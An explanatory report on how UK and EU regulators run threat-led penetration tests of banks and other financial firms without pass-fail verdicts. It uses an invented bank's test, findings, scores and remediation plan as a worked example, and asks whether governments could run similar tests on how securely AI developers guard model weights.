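# Reporting findings instead of pass-fail verdicts in financial penetration tests, and whether to do the same for AI weight security

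## How financial firms are tested by simulated attack

A threat-led penetration test is a covert simulated attack on an organisation's live systems, modelled on real attackers likely to target it. Financial authorities in the United Kingdom and the European Union use these tests on firms whose failure would hurt the wider economy, such as big banks, exchanges, insurers and payment companies. The firm hires the attackers, and officials from the authority follow the work throughout. Most employees, including those who defend the firm's computers, don't know about the test while it runs. When it ends, the firm gets a list of weaknesses with their causes and recommended fixes. The authority deliberately gives no pass-fail verdict on whether the firm met a stated security standard.

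### How it differs from a penetration test and an audit

In an ordinary penetration test, a company asks specialists to break into a website or a payment server and report the outdated software and careless settings they find. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's handbook for threat-led tests, describes ordinary tests as detailed and useful. But they often cover a single system in isolation and leave out the people and procedures around it.

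In a threat-led test, the testers imitate a likely attacker. Suppose a criminal gang wants to send itself money through a bank's payment system. It might send a forged email to someone in the personnel department, use that person's account to reach other machines, and work towards the payment system over several weeks. The testers try the same route. They learn whether the payment server has a flaw, whether the employee opens the email, and whether anyone notices the intruder.

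Auditors work in the open and compare a firm's policies, records and controls with a written standard. They can establish that a bank has a procedure for answering security alarms at night. It is much harder to learn from documents whether staff answer a real alarm, particularly when they know that an auditor is in the building.

The detailed EU rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), divide the attack into six steps. The testers collect information about the target, prepare tools suited to its systems and staff, and launch the operation. They then compromise servers or trick employees, move on to more valuable machines, and finally go after the data or systems agreed in advance. The testers may not destroy equipment without authorisation or deliberately interrupt a critical service, and the ECB also wants contracts to rule out blackmail, threats and bribes.

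The tests run on live systems that customers are using, so a mistake could crash a service or corrupt data. The authorities accept that risk, with safeguards, because testing live systems is more realistic. They also keep the tests secret from defenders, because the European Commission reasons that defenders who knew of a test would be more alert than usual, which would change the result.

### The parties

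Inside the firm, a small control team (called the control group in the UK scheme) knows of the test and manages it. Defenders who spot the intrusion will treat it as real, so the team's members sit near the top of the firm's chain for reporting security incidents, where they can stop defenders from calling the police without revealing the test. The control team can also halt the test if it threatens to do damage.

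The blue team is the organisation's own defenders, who are not told about the test. The ECB defines this group broadly to include all other staff of the firm and of the suppliers involved.

Two outside parties, a threat intelligence provider and a red team, do most of the work. The provider studies which attackers are likely to target the firm and how they operate. It also looks for information those attackers could find beforehand, such as leaked passwords or details employees have posted online, and uses its research to write attack scenarios. The red team then carries out the simulated attack, trying to reach targets agreed in advance, called flags, such as access to a particular payment system. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a leg-up, which is information or access that lets it continue to the later stages.

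A clumsy red team could do real harm, so the authorities are strict about who may serve on one. The EU rules specify a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two further testers with two years each. In the UK, the Bank of England accredits the companies that provide red teams. EU firms may sometimes use their own employees as the red team, but the largest banks must use external testers, and the threat intelligence provider must always come from outside the firm.

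The test manager is the authority's official who oversees one test and checks that it follows the rules. Supervisors are the authority's staff who oversee the firm permanently and can require it to act. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities to ensure that the test manager does not also supervise the firm during the test, citing the test's learning purpose and confidentiality. The ECB lets each authority decide whether supervisors take part throughout or stay out altogether.

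The UK does not separate testing from supervision in this way. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the guide for participating firms, the regulator's team includes supervisors as well as cyber specialists, and it uses the test documents to form a view of the firm's security. A British bank gets no verdict, but the supervisors who have power over it see its weaknesses.

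### From CBEST to DORA

The UK scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014. The Bank of England runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (which oversees conduct and markets). CBEST is part of their ordinary supervision.

TIBER-EU followed in 2018 as a common European framework for the same kind of test. Countries choose whether to adopt it, and those that do, including the Netherlands, Germany and Italy, run national versions. One aim was to stop incompatible national schemes from multiplying, since a bank active in several countries might otherwise need a separate test in each. The current edition is dated January 2025 and was published on 11 February, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Eurosystem updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA* (2025).

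The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, made the tests a legal duty for selected firms. The technical standards are in the Delegated Regulation already mentioned, which the Commission adopted in February 2025 and published on 18 June. DORA required the drafters to follow the voluntary TIBER-EU framework, which supplied most of the standards' content. The two are close enough that a firm can use the ECB's TIBER-EU handbook to meet its legal duty.

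The EU standards name the firms that must normally undergo a test:

- banks that regulators have classed as systemically important, globally or nationally;
- payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years, and electronic money institutions of similar size;
- all central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns which securities, and all central counterparties, which stand between buyer and seller in a trade;
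- the leading electronic trading venues;
- the largest insurers.

An authority can excuse a firm on this list if its risk or importance does not justify a test, and can add other firms, such as crypto-asset companies. The UK's CBEST guide contains no such thresholds. The regulators agree a list of firms, a firm can ask to take part, and a serious incident can prompt a test.

Article 26 of DORA requires selected EU firms to repeat the test at least every three years, although the authority can shorten or lengthen the interval (text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2025). *Threat-Led Penetration Testing, explained*, on the website DORA TLPT, puts the end of the first cycle at 17 January 2028. TIBER-EU has the same three-year norm, which the ECB explains by the cost and staff time that a test takes.

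A CBEST project lasts 9 to 12 months on average. The Bank of England gives indicative figures of 6 weeks to set up the test, 10 for threat intelligence, 14 for the attack and its assessment, and 4 to close. These total 34 weeks, or about eight months, so the average project takes longer than the indicative figures. Hiring the testers is one step that varies a good deal in length.

An EU test can take longer still. The firm has up to six months to prepare. Threat intelligence typically takes about 4 weeks, and the attack must last at least 12. The blue team then has up to 10 weeks to write its own account, and the firm has up to 8 more to submit its summary and its remediation plan, which sets out how it will fix each finding. Even with the shortest permitted attack, a firm that uses all the time allowed will need more than a year.

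### Why the authorities give no verdict

The ECB states that the test "will not result in a 'pass or fail'" but is meant to give all parties an insight into strengths and weaknesses. The Bank of England also says in its guide that a "CBEST assessment is not a pass/fail test". It makes the point in passing, while explaining how the regulator and the firm discuss repairs, and gives no reason there.

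Neither DORA's articles on testing (24 to 27) nor the Delegated Regulation explicitly rules out a pass-fail verdict, but their requirements imply that there is none. The firm must submit a summary of the findings, a remediation plan and documents showing that it ran the test correctly. The authority must then provide an attestation, which confirms that the test met the requirements but does not cover how well the firm defended itself. The standards set no pass mark. They also explicitly mirror the method and structure of TIBER-EU, so it would be odd to read a verdict into them. Still, a firm that wanted to quote a legal promise of "no pass or fail" would have to quote the ECB's framework instead of DORA.

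The ECB's first reason is trust. Its sentence on pass or fail directly follows a remark that a test yields meaningful results only if everyone works closely together "in a spirit of trust and cooperation". The ECB does not explain the connection, but the firm's own employees propose which systems to test, choose the flags, hire the red team and hand out the leg-ups. If a bad result meant failing, they would have a motive to do each of these things less honestly.

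Removing the pass-fail verdict weakens a firm's motive to manipulate the test but doesn't eliminate it. The Bank of England lists manipulations that testers should report to it: leaving vulnerable systems out of the test, warning the defenders, altering the final report, and pressing the testers for a favourable result. The Bank evidently thinks a firm might do these things to impress its regulator even when the firm cannot fail the test.

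In all the EU documents, the reason given for not issuing a pass-fail verdict is learning. The European Commission says a test should be "a learning experience", and the procedure reflects this. After the attack, the red team and the blue team go through it together step by step. They then hold a joint exercise, called purple teaming, in which they can discuss or try out attacks that the red team had no time to complete. Defenders learn more from these sessions if they can admit what they missed. None of this proves that a verdict would stop people from learning, and a firm could in principle receive a mark and still learn from the test. The authorities' position is a judgement about how people behave when they are being tested, and the framework documents cite no data for it.

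The last reason is that a test gives an incomplete picture of a firm's security. The ECB describes TIBER tests as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments" and asks supervisors to keep that in mind when they follow up the results. As a rule of thumb, it considers ten critical functions per firm a sensible maximum, and the red team may not attack every function in scope. The Bank of England points out that real attackers may also have months to prepare, which is longer than the red team has, and need not obey the law.

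A red team's failure to capture its flags in 14 weeks does not show that a foreign intelligence service would fail in a year. This is a strong argument against awarding a pass. It is a weaker argument against declaring a fail, because a red team that reaches a critical system unaided has shown that a route existed. However, a red team may reach a flag only because the control team gave it a leg-up past an earlier defence, and a count of captured flags would then make the firm look worse than it was.

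### Four kinds of result

A security test can produce four kinds of result, and the financial schemes use three of them.

| Kind of result | What it tells the reader | CBEST | TIBER-EU and DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Whether the firm met a set standard | None | None |
| Graded score | How capable the firm is, on a scale | Scores for threat intelligence and for detection and response | None required |
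| List of findings | Which weaknesses the testers found, and their causes | Yes | Yes |
| Statement of proper conduct | Whether the test followed the rules | Minimum criteria for a test to count as CBEST | Attestation |

CBEST scores a firm's threat intelligence and its detection and response, but does not pass or fail the firm. For the threat intelligence score, the firm first rates itself on a series of indicators and collects evidence for each rating. The threat intelligence provider then challenges the ratings based on what it expects from similar firms, and the two agree on final scores. The red team's company assesses detection and response in much the same way, partly by interviewing the defenders. Both assessments go to the regulator, and the firm has no right to vet them first. The scores are not verdicts because no one has set a minimum passing score, but a regulator could set one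 at any time, which would effectively turn the scores into verdicts.

The attestation is the result most easily misread, because it can be mistaken for certification, a formal statement that an organisation or product meets a standard. A bank whose defences failed on the first day can receive an attestation if it ran the test properly and submitted the required documents. The attestation lets authorities in other EU countries accept the test without repeating it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the standards lists this cross-border acceptance among DORA's aims.

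Governments could run the same kind of test on AI developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models and hold their weights. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are expensive to produce but are stored as computer files, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A thief can also try to remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. If the model is good at finding ways into computer systems, for example, the theft gives that ability to a criminal group or a hostile state, and much of the harm falls on people who had no say in how well the developer guarded its files. A government therefore has good reason not to rely on the developer's own description of its defences, and a simulated theft would show how well they withstand an attack.

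## Setting the targets and writing up the findings

A simulated theft of model weights would need agreed targets, rules for the attack and a written result. The financial schemes have detailed procedures for all of these, which can be illustrated with an invented bank. The bank depends on one system that stores customer records, one that sends payments and one that runs online banking.

### Choosing the targets

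When an EU authority notifies a firm of a test, the firm has three months to submit a project plan and six months to submit a scope document. The European Commission requires the document to list all of the firm's critical or important functions, which are activities whose failure would seriously damage its finances, its services or its ability to keep its licence. The firm must give a reason for including or excluding each one, so a bank that wants to leave out its oldest payment system has to justify that in writing. The board and the authority both approve the document.

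For each function in the test, the firm names the supporting systems and proposes flags, which are the goals the testers try to reach. A flag can concern confidentiality (whether outsiders can read the data), integrity (whether they can alter it), authenticity (whether they can forge its origin) or availability (whether they can stop the system from working). The ECB asks for at least one flag per system. The flags don't specify a route, so the testers may enter through any part of the firm's network, including a forgotten, unimportant server.

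The invented bank sets three flags. For flag A, the testers must copy a marked file from the customer records. For flag B, they must prepare a fraudulent payment that needs only one more click to go out. For flag C, they must gain enough control over the online banking servers to be able to shut them down, but not shut them down.

In the UK, the regulator chooses which business services to test. The firm then proposes which of the systems behind them to include, based on an assessment of what would happen if they failed. The two sides agree on "compromise actions", the Bank of England's term for what the testers will try to do to each system. This arrangement gives a British firm less room to steer the test away from a weak area, although it still knows its own systems much better than the regulator does.

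### Writing the scenarios

Each scenario describes an attacker, a motive and a likely route to the flags. The threat intelligence provider proposes a broad set of scenarios with different attackers and methods, which together cover every function in the test. The head of the control team then selects at least three. The European Commission requires one scenario that threatens availability, one that threatens integrity and one that threatens confidentiality.

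The head of the control team has to consider the provider's recommendation, the test manager's views and the testers' opinion of what they can carry out. At most one scenario, which the ECB calls "scenario-X", may depart from known threats. It lets the testers use methods that nobody has seen yet but that the provider expects attackers to adopt.

CBEST participants must always discuss attacks by a dishonest employee or through a supplier. These take more preparation, because the testers may need a real employee's user profile and a working laptop. Some attacks are too dangerous to complete on live systems. The Bank of England suggests that testers can stop once they are able to destroy data, for example. It also holds a three-hour workshop before the attack, at which the regulator comments on the threat intelligence and the testers present their draft plan.

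In the first scenario at the invented bank, a criminal group steals customer records and demands a ransom. In the second, thieves try to send themselves money. In the third, a hostile state wants to take down online banking during an election.

### Planning the leg-ups

The testers turn the scenarios into a detailed plan, a step the ECB expects to take two or three weeks. They set dates for getting into the network, moving through it and completing the attack. They also list the leg-ups they may need and the deadline for each. If they are still stuck at the deadline, the control team provides the leg-up. The team has to prepare leg-ups in advance, since a user account that appears overnight with unusual rights could alert the defenders.

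The ECB says the control team should not help the testers by giving them direct access to a flag or switching off a security control. Leg-ups outside the plan need approval from both the control team and the test manager, and someone must record each one.

In CBEST, providing a leg-up is also called "de-chaining", because it breaks the chain of steps an attacker would normally have to complete in order. The Bank of England wants the plan to state, for each step, what counts as success and under what conditions the testers may ask for help.

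Leg-ups make the test less realistic, but without one, a bank whose outer defences held for twelve weeks would learn nothing from the test about what happens once an intruder is inside. A real intruder might still get in by bribing an employee, which the testers are not allowed to do.

Firms can also give the testers background information before the attack, such as a description of the payment system. The ECB calls this a "grey box" approach and reports that firms gain more from a test when they share more. Each firm decides how much to share, but the information should be something an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no legal limits.

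### Twelve weeks of attack

In an EU test, the attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers can run the scenarios one after another or at the same time, and they don't have to follow the plan exactly. If one route fails, the ECB expects them to look for another, as a capable attacker would. They report progress to the control team and the test manager at least once a week. CBEST testers also usually give weekly updates, which cover the flags they have captured and when they may need help.

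If a defender notices the attack, the control team has to keep the alarm from spreading while letting the defenders do enough of their normal work to show how they respond. The control team and the testers propose a way to continue in secret, which the test manager must approve. The testers might abandon the machine that led to their detection and start again elsewhere. If there is no other way to preserve secrecy, the control team can tell a defender about the test, with the test manager's agreement.

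As a last resort, the testers and defenders can finish a scenario together. The European Commission describes several ways to do this, including "catch-and-release", in which the defenders catch the testers and then let them carry on. This limited form of purple teaming counts towards the 12-week minimum, even though that part of the test is no longer covert. The firm has to disclose this in its summary.

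The testers may also find a vulnerability so serious that leaving it open would be reckless. The ECB allows the firm to start fixing it during the test, in consultation with the test manager and with as little disruption to the test as possible.

The invented bank's test lasts the minimum 12 weeks. The testers trick an employee into giving away a password, work their way to the customer records and reach flag A in week 5 without help. They then spend three weeks trying to enter the payments department's part of the network. The deadline in the plan passes, and in week 8 the control team gives them a login for an ordinary computer in that department. They reach flag B in week 9. In week 10 the defenders notice a strange login near the online banking servers and cut it off within an hour. The testers try a second route to flag C but run out of time.

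### The reports and the replay

After the attack, the head of the control team tells the defenders that it was a test. The red team then has four weeks to write its report. The European Commission requires it to cover:

- the flags that the testers reached and those they did not;
- the routes and methods that worked and those that failed;
- any leg-ups and any departures from the plan;
- what the testers know of the defenders' response;
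- the weaknesses they found, with the criticality of each;
- the root causes of successful attacks, and recommended fixes in order of priority.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) also requires testers to support their statements with evidence such as log files and screenshots, and to list any tools they may have left on the firm's machines. They should also state how skilled an attacker would have needed to be. The firm has a more urgent problem if a moderately skilled hacker with ready-made tools could have carried out an attack that the scenario attributed to a foreign intelligence service.

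The defenders write their own report, due ten weeks after the attack ends. They go through the red team's steps, list the ones they detected and attach the matching log entries. They also assess the red team's findings and give their own view of the root causes. This is partly a check on the red team, since the defenders have records it never saw.

The replay and the purple teaming exercise have the same deadline. The testers use the replay to explain what else they could have done with more time. The ECB strongly recommends waiting until the defenders' report is nearly complete. Otherwise the defenders would mostly hear the testers' version of events. The invented bank would probably use the purple teaming session to finish the attack on online banking.

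The authority then checks that both reports contain the required information. The rules set no deadline for this check, so the ECB warns that the closing phase may exceed 18 weeks. The firm's eight weeks for the test summary and the remediation plan start only when the authority notifies the firm that the check is complete. The summary covers the scope, the flags, the leg-ups, the defenders' detections, the findings and their causes. The authority can ask for a version without sensitive details such as machine names, because the full reports would be very useful to a real attacker.

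CBEST moves faster at this stage. The testers generally deliver a draft report within two weeks, and the regulator holds a workshop to review it with the firm and both providers. The firm can point out inaccuracies before the testers finalise the report. The Bank of England considers this legitimate and distinguishes it from pressing the testers for a favourable result.

### One finding in full

The ECB requires the testers to sort each finding by criticality, complexity and type of security work. The types, which come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, are identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The ECB does not define complexity. In the example below, a finding from the invented bank, it means how hard the attack was to carry out.

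| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Payments staff can read the password of an administrator account |
| Scenario and flag | Thieves try to send themselves money; flag B |
| What happened | In week 9 the testers searched a shared folder from an ordinary payments computer. They found a program file containing an administrator's password for the payment system. They used it to create a €1 payment and approve it under a second name, and stopped before sending it. |
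| Leg-up | The control team supplied the login for the payments computer in week 8. The testers needed no further help. |
| Evidence | Login records with times, and a screenshot of the unsent payment |
| Defenders' response | The testers saw none |
| Type | Protect, detect |
| Criticality | Critical: the account controls a system that the bank cannot do without |
| Complexity | Low: the testers used only standard office software |
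| Impact in a real attack | A thief could have sent large payments until staff checked the accounts that evening |
| Provisional root cause | Nobody is responsible for accounts that programs use. The bank's yearly review of access rights covers only employees' accounts, so the password stayed in the folder for three years. |
| Fix for the finding | Change the password, delete the file and search other shared folders for passwords. Priority: immediate |
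| Fix for the root cause | Give every such account an owner and include it in the yearly review. Priority: high |

The table has separate fixes for the finding and the root cause because the ECB requires them. Changing the password would close this hole within minutes. But if nobody looks after the bank's other program accounts, the next red team will probably find another password. The ECB calls the testers' analysis of causes provisional, and the analysis is meant to give the defenders something to discuss in the replay. The testers are outsiders, and even after twelve weeks in a bank's network they may know little about how the bank reviews access rights.

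The defenders' report can change a finding. For example, the testers might correctly report that they saw no response when they used the administrator account, while the defenders' records show that the payment system raised an alarm, which went to a mailbox that nobody reads at night. The bank would then know that it needs someone to read the alarms, whereas it might have bought a new alarm system based on the red team's report alone.

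Leg-ups make it harder to rate how serious a finding is. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024), written for a sister scheme of CBEST, asks testers to rate each finding's impact and its "speed of impact", meaning how quickly and easily an attacker could cause the harm. The highest speed rating is for easy attacks on firms that lack important controls, where the testers needed no help. The lowest is for attacks that relied on the firm's help and faced effective controls. In the invented finding, the attack was easy and the controls were poor, but the testers had help. It fits neither description, so the testers would have to use their judgement. A high rating seems right to me, because any dishonest employee in the payments department starts with the login that the testers had to be given.

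### Signs of a weak write-up

The severity ratings in weak reports often come straight from a technical scale. Such scales describe a flaw in isolation, while the ECB wants testers to consider where the flaw is, how close it is to a critical system and what an attacker could do next. For example, a readable password in a shared folder is a minor problem if it only gives access to harmless information.

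Another sign is a root cause that only repeats the finding. An explanation such as "The password was exposed because staff did not protect it" gives the bank nothing to fix except that one password. Vague recommendations are a similar problem, because nobody can later check whether the bank has carried them out.

Even in official examples, a rating can contradict the finding it describes. The Bank of England's STAR-FS template includes a sample finding called "Poor detection capability", with a recommendation to review monitoring and response, but rates its speed of impact as low. The template defines a low rating as meaning that the main detection controls are well designed and work effectively. The sample is only there to show the layout, but comparing ratings with descriptions would catch the same mistake in a real report.

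Reports can also be vague about failure. "Flag C not reached" could mean that the defenders stopped the testers, that time ran out or that nobody tried. The STAR-FS template helps by marking each attack method as a success, a failure or not tried. It also covers which controls would have had to fail for the testers to succeed. For flag C, the invented bank's report should say that the defenders blocked one route and that the testers did not have time to finish the second.

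The authority's check won't necessarily catch these problems. The European Commission requires the authority to confirm that the two reports contain the required information, but a report can have a section on root causes that explains none of them well. The defenders are better placed to object, because they know the systems and will have to work with the repairs.

### Three rules, two verdicts

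The invented bank's results could support either verdict, depending on the rule:

| Rule | Flags that count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The bank fails if the testers reach any flag | A and B | Fail |
| The bank fails if the testers reach most flags unaided | A, so one of three | Pass |
| The bank fails if the testers reach most flags by any means | A and B, so two of three | Fail |

Each rule has some justification. The first makes sense because a real thief needs to succeed only once. The second gives the bank credit for keeping the testers out of the payments department for three weeks. The third treats the leg-up as a substitute for the extra months a real attacker might have.

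The second rule passes the bank and ignores flag B, although the exposed password is a critical weakness that any payments employee could exploit. The first rule fails the bank, but it would also do so if the testers had reached only flag A, so the verdict would be the same whether or not thieves could send payments. In a list of findings, the bank sees both weaknesses and the help the testers received.

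An authority could write a less crude rule, for instance by giving some flags more weight or by judging each leg-up separately. But someone would then have to decide how much a stolen customer file counts relative to a fraudulent payment, and they would have to decide before the test for the rule to be fair.

### Why results are hard to compare between firms

A second bank that also loses two flags out of three, one of them after a leg-up, may be much more or less secure than the first. The providers tailor the scenarios to each firm, so the second bank may have faced a simulated attack by an intelligence service while the first faced one by ordinary criminals.

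The number of flags can also change the result. If the invented bank had added two flags on well-guarded systems and the testers had reached neither, they would have captured two of five instead of two of three. The bank would then pass under the third rule, even though its weaknesses were the same.

The ECB allows leg-ups both when the firm has successfully protected itself and when the testers are short of time. A report that records a leg-up in week 8 could therefore describe a bank whose good defences stopped the testers, or one whose testers fell behind because they spent three weeks on a different scenario. The findings also depend on when the leg-up is given. If the invented bank's control team had waited until week 12, the testers would probably have missed flag B.

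Even whether the testers achieved their goal can be a matter of judgement. In a worked example in the STAR-FS template, the testers gain extensive access but do not release destructive software because the systems are too important. They and the firm agree that the access is sufficient evidence, so the scenario counts as achieved. This is sensible, but another firm might have argued for "partially achieved".

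Authorities could make results more comparable by using the same scenario everywhere, but an insurer and a stock exchange have different systems and attackers, so a common scenario would poorly imitate the attacks that at least one of them should expect. Findings are easier to compare than flag counts. If ten reports describe passwords stored in shared folders, a regulator can see a common problem even though the attacks were otherwise very different.

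### CBEST's two scores

CBEST scores each firm on threat intelligence and on detection and response, using the same indicators for every firm. Threat intelligence here means the firm's own ability to learn who might attack it and how. Both assessments take place after the attack, because questions beforehand could make staff suspect a test.

For threat intelligence, CBEST uses a tool from CREST, the professional body for security testing companies. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Threat Intelligence Maturity Assessment Guide* (2024) explains how the same tool works in the sister scheme, where the assessment is optional. The tool covers 18 steps in four areas: governance, planning, intelligence operations and management of the intelligence function. The firm answers each indicator on a range from "No" to "Fully", and "Don't know" lowers the score. Results range from 1 (least effective) to 5.

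Before the firm starts, the threat intelligence provider sets a target for each step, based on what it expects of such firms. Suppose it gives the invented bank a target of 4 for planning, and the bank rates itself at 4. The provider asks for evidence and learns that the bank drew up a list of its intelligence needs three years ago and has not updated it since. They agree on a score of 3. The tool then shows the score next to the target, so the bank can see that it fell short.

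The target comes close to a pass mark, but a private provider sets it using its own judgement, and missing it leads to a recommendation instead of a formal failure. Two providers might set different targets for the same bank, which limits how far anyone can compare one firm's gap with another's.

The detection and response assessment relies more on description. CBEST has its own form, which combines numerical and descriptive indicators. The version in the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Detection & Response Assessment Guide* (2024) has only one graded item, on the team that monitors the firm's systems for attacks. A firm scores low if it has no such team, medium if limitations reduce the team's ability to analyse system records, and high if the team monitors all activity and has the capacity to analyse every alert.

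The remaining questions on the form are for gathering evidence. They cover when the firm detected each intrusion and how long it took to contain it. They also cover whether the firm's own security work revealed the intruder, staff noticed something else, such as a slow computer, or the testers had to tell the firm. The last questions cover how many critical systems the testers compromised and whether anyone told the monitoring team about the test, since a leak would make fast detection much less impressive.

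The invented bank would probably score medium because nobody reads its alarms at night. The regulator has to read the answers, not just the grade, to learn that the defenders caught the testers within an hour near online banking but missed them completely in the payment system.

In CBEST, the testing company must complete this assessment within two weeks of the attack. The Bank of England describes the result as an unbiased opinion, although the firm chose and paid the testing company. The Bank does not let the firm vet the results, and it requires an accredited specialist to vouch for the evidence and the scores.

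The scores let the regulators look for patterns across firms, and the Bank of England (2024) has used the threat intelligence assessments to report weaknesses in the sector. But CBEST does not add the two assessments together or combine them with the flags into an overall grade. It would be hard to do so sensibly, because a bank can have an excellent threat intelligence team and still leave a password in a shared folder.

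Testers may still express an overall opinion. In the Bank of England's STAR-FS template, they tell the board whether the firm's security is above, within or below the level they would expect for that type of organisation. A board that reads "below" will probably take it as a fail, even if the scheme doesn't call it one. Unlike a bare verdict, the opinion comes with the main weaknesses behind it, so the board can ask what the firm will do about each one.

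## Remediation plans, supervisory follow-up and attestation

A firm that gets findings instead of a grade still has to act on them. Its remediation plan sets out the repairs, and its supervisor can check whether the firm has made them. The attestation covers only how the test was conducted.

### The plan, field by field

An EU firm has eight weeks to produce its remediation plan, starting once the authority has checked the two test reports. The firm sends the plan to the authority that oversaw the test and to its supervisor, if that is a different authority. Urgent repairs can start before the reports have been checked. The invented bank, for example, would change its exposed password at once instead of waiting four months.

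In Article 13 of the Delegated Regulation, the European Commission requires five items for each finding. For the password that the testers found in the payments department, the invented bank could write:

| Required item | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Shortcoming | Any payments employee could read an administrator's password and use it to create and approve payments. |
| Measures, priority and completion | Immediate: change the password and delete the file (done). High: send the payment system's alarms to staff on night duty, within one month. High: give every account that a program uses an owner, and add these accounts to the yearly review, within six months. |
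| Root cause | Nobody is responsible for accounts that programs use. Alarms go to a mailbox that nobody reads at night. |
| Responsible staff | Head of payment systems; head of security monitoring for the alarms |
| Risks | Of not acting: an employee, or an intruder with an employee's login, could send large payments. Of acting: the program that pays salaries overnight uses the old password and will stop unless staff update it too. |

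The firm now has to describe the shortcoming in its own words, even though the red team has already described it. "A file was in the wrong folder" would be accurate, but the board would not learn from it that any payments employee could have approved a fraudulent payment.

The measures should include, where relevant, better ways to identify, prevent, detect and respond to attacks. At the invented bank, the new password helps prevent attacks and the rerouted alarm helps detect them. The regulation sets no maximum time for a repair. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025), the firm sets its own date for closing each finding, based on how critical it is.

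By this stage the red team and the defenders have each proposed a root cause, and the firm has to settle on one. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, which draws on 13 tests, warns that quick repairs are not enough unless the firm also addresses the underlying weakness.

The regulation lets a firm name either staff or "functions" as responsible, so the firm could just write "IT department". The ECB is stricter and wants one person at management level to own the whole plan, and an owner for each finding. A supervisor can then call a particular manager and ask why a fix is late.

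The last item makes the bank consider whether a repair could cause an outage. The risk of doing nothing may matter more later on, because once the bank has written down that an employee could steal large sums, its managers can't claim they didn't know.

A firm may still decide not to fix a finding straight away. The ECB allows this if the risk is within the firm's "risk appetite", meaning the amount of risk it is willing to accept, or if a repair would cost far more than it is worth. The firm has to justify the decision. This is sensible when a bank has more findings than its engineers can fix at once. But authorities test big banks because their failure would hurt other people, and a bank may not consider those people when it sets its risk appetite. Supervisors should therefore check whether the justification includes losses to people outside the bank.

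### Agreeing the plan

In the UK, the firm and the regulator start discussing remediation before the firm has drafted a plan. At the workshop on the testers' report, the control group leads a first discussion of what the firm might do. The control group then drafts a plan using a Bank of England template and sends it to the regulator. At a separate remediation workshop, the firm and the regulator review the weaknesses, discuss the regulator's comments on the draft and agree on changes.

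The Bank of England wants a CBEST plan to cover the red team's findings and improvements in the weakest areas of the firm's two scored assessments. If the invented bank were British, its plan would therefore include updating its three-year-old list of intelligence needs. The firm has to explain what each technical finding means for its important services, and how the board, senior managers and risk staff contributed to the plan.

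The Bank also expects the firm to check whether parts of the business outside the test have the same weaknesses. For example, a firm that found a password in a payments folder would also search the mortgage department's folders. This partly makes up for the limited number of systems one test can cover.

The British regulator is responsible for accepting the plan. The EU documents are less consistent. DORA's Article 26, unofficially copied in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), refers to a stage "after reports and remediation plans have been agreed" without naming who has to agree. The Delegated Regulation requires the firm to submit its test summary for approval, but only to "provide" the plan. In the main text of the ECB's framework, the authority approves both documents before it issues the attestation, but in a table at the back, it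 approves the summary and only receives information about the plan.

Whether the procedure includes a formal approval may not matter much in practice, because a supervisor who thinks a plan is too slow can object to it either way. It would matter more if a firm wanted its attestation quickly and its authority was unhappy with the plan, because the firm could argue that the regulation does not mention approval.

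### Following up the repairs

British supervisors track a CBEST remediation plan much like any other regulatory project. The Bank of England expects the tracking to take 6 to 12 months, or longer if the plan requires. The firm sends updates using the template and formally confirms when it has closed each action. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* calls the agreed plans "the primary focus" for recently tested firms that need to improve their security.

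The follow-up procedure does not include a second attack, so a firm can report an action as closed, and a supervisor can accept this, without anyone having tried the original attack route again. Some repairs are easy to confirm on paper. For example, the invented bank can show a list of its program accounts with an owner next to each. But only a real or simulated intrusion would show whether night staff now respond properly to alarms.

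For the largest banks in the euro area, the ECB is both the testing authority and the supervisor. Its 2025 *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* explains how it combines the two roles. (The SSM, or Single Supervisory Mechanism, is the system through which the ECB and national authorities supervise these banks.) The ECB's test team works in the directorate that inspects banks on site, while a separate joint supervisory team handles each bank's ongoing supervision. The ECB can also assign a test to a national team.

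The guide gives the supervisory team a role before and after the attack, but none during it. The ECB consults the team when deciding whether to test the bank, and again before the test manager approves the scope. After the attack, the team assesses the results and the remediation plan. It is then responsible for including the results in its supervision and following them up, in consultation with the test manager. The guide sets no period for this follow-up comparable to the UK's 6 to 12 months.

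The supervisors of these and other EU firms work from two documents, a test summary and a remediation plan. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025), the summary gives an overview to people who took no part in the test. The plan helps the firm organise its repairs and helps supervisors follow them up. Supervisors need both, because a supervisor who reads only the plan might see "change the password" without learning that the testers had help getting into the payments department.

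### Learning and supervision

The authorities want firms to learn from a test and supervisors to use the results. Suppose a defender at the invented bank admits during the replay that his team stopped reading alarms at night because most were false. The bank can now deal with the false alarms, which nobody had mentioned in the reports. But the defender may keep quiet if he expects his words to reach the supervisor.

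The EU rules try to avoid this by keeping test managers out of the firm's supervision, but the European Commission only encourages authorities to "consider" the separation, and authorities short of staff or expertise can do without it. The separation also lasts only as long as the test.

After the test, the Commission asks test managers and supervisors to work closely together on the summary and the remediation plan, so that supervisors interpret the findings correctly and know, for instance, which flags the testers needed help to reach.

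The two groups may also belong to different organisations. In some countries, the central bank might oversee tests while another authority supervises the firm. The European Commission then requires the two authorities to share any information about the test that either needs for its duties. So the separation affects who attends the weekly meetings but doesn't keep the results from the supervisor.

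The separation may still help. In week 8, the invented bank's control team has to tell the test manager that the testers are stuck and need a login. That conversation is easier if the test manager will not later decide whether to penalise the bank. This benefit is plausible, but the framework documents contain no comparison of tests with and without the separation.

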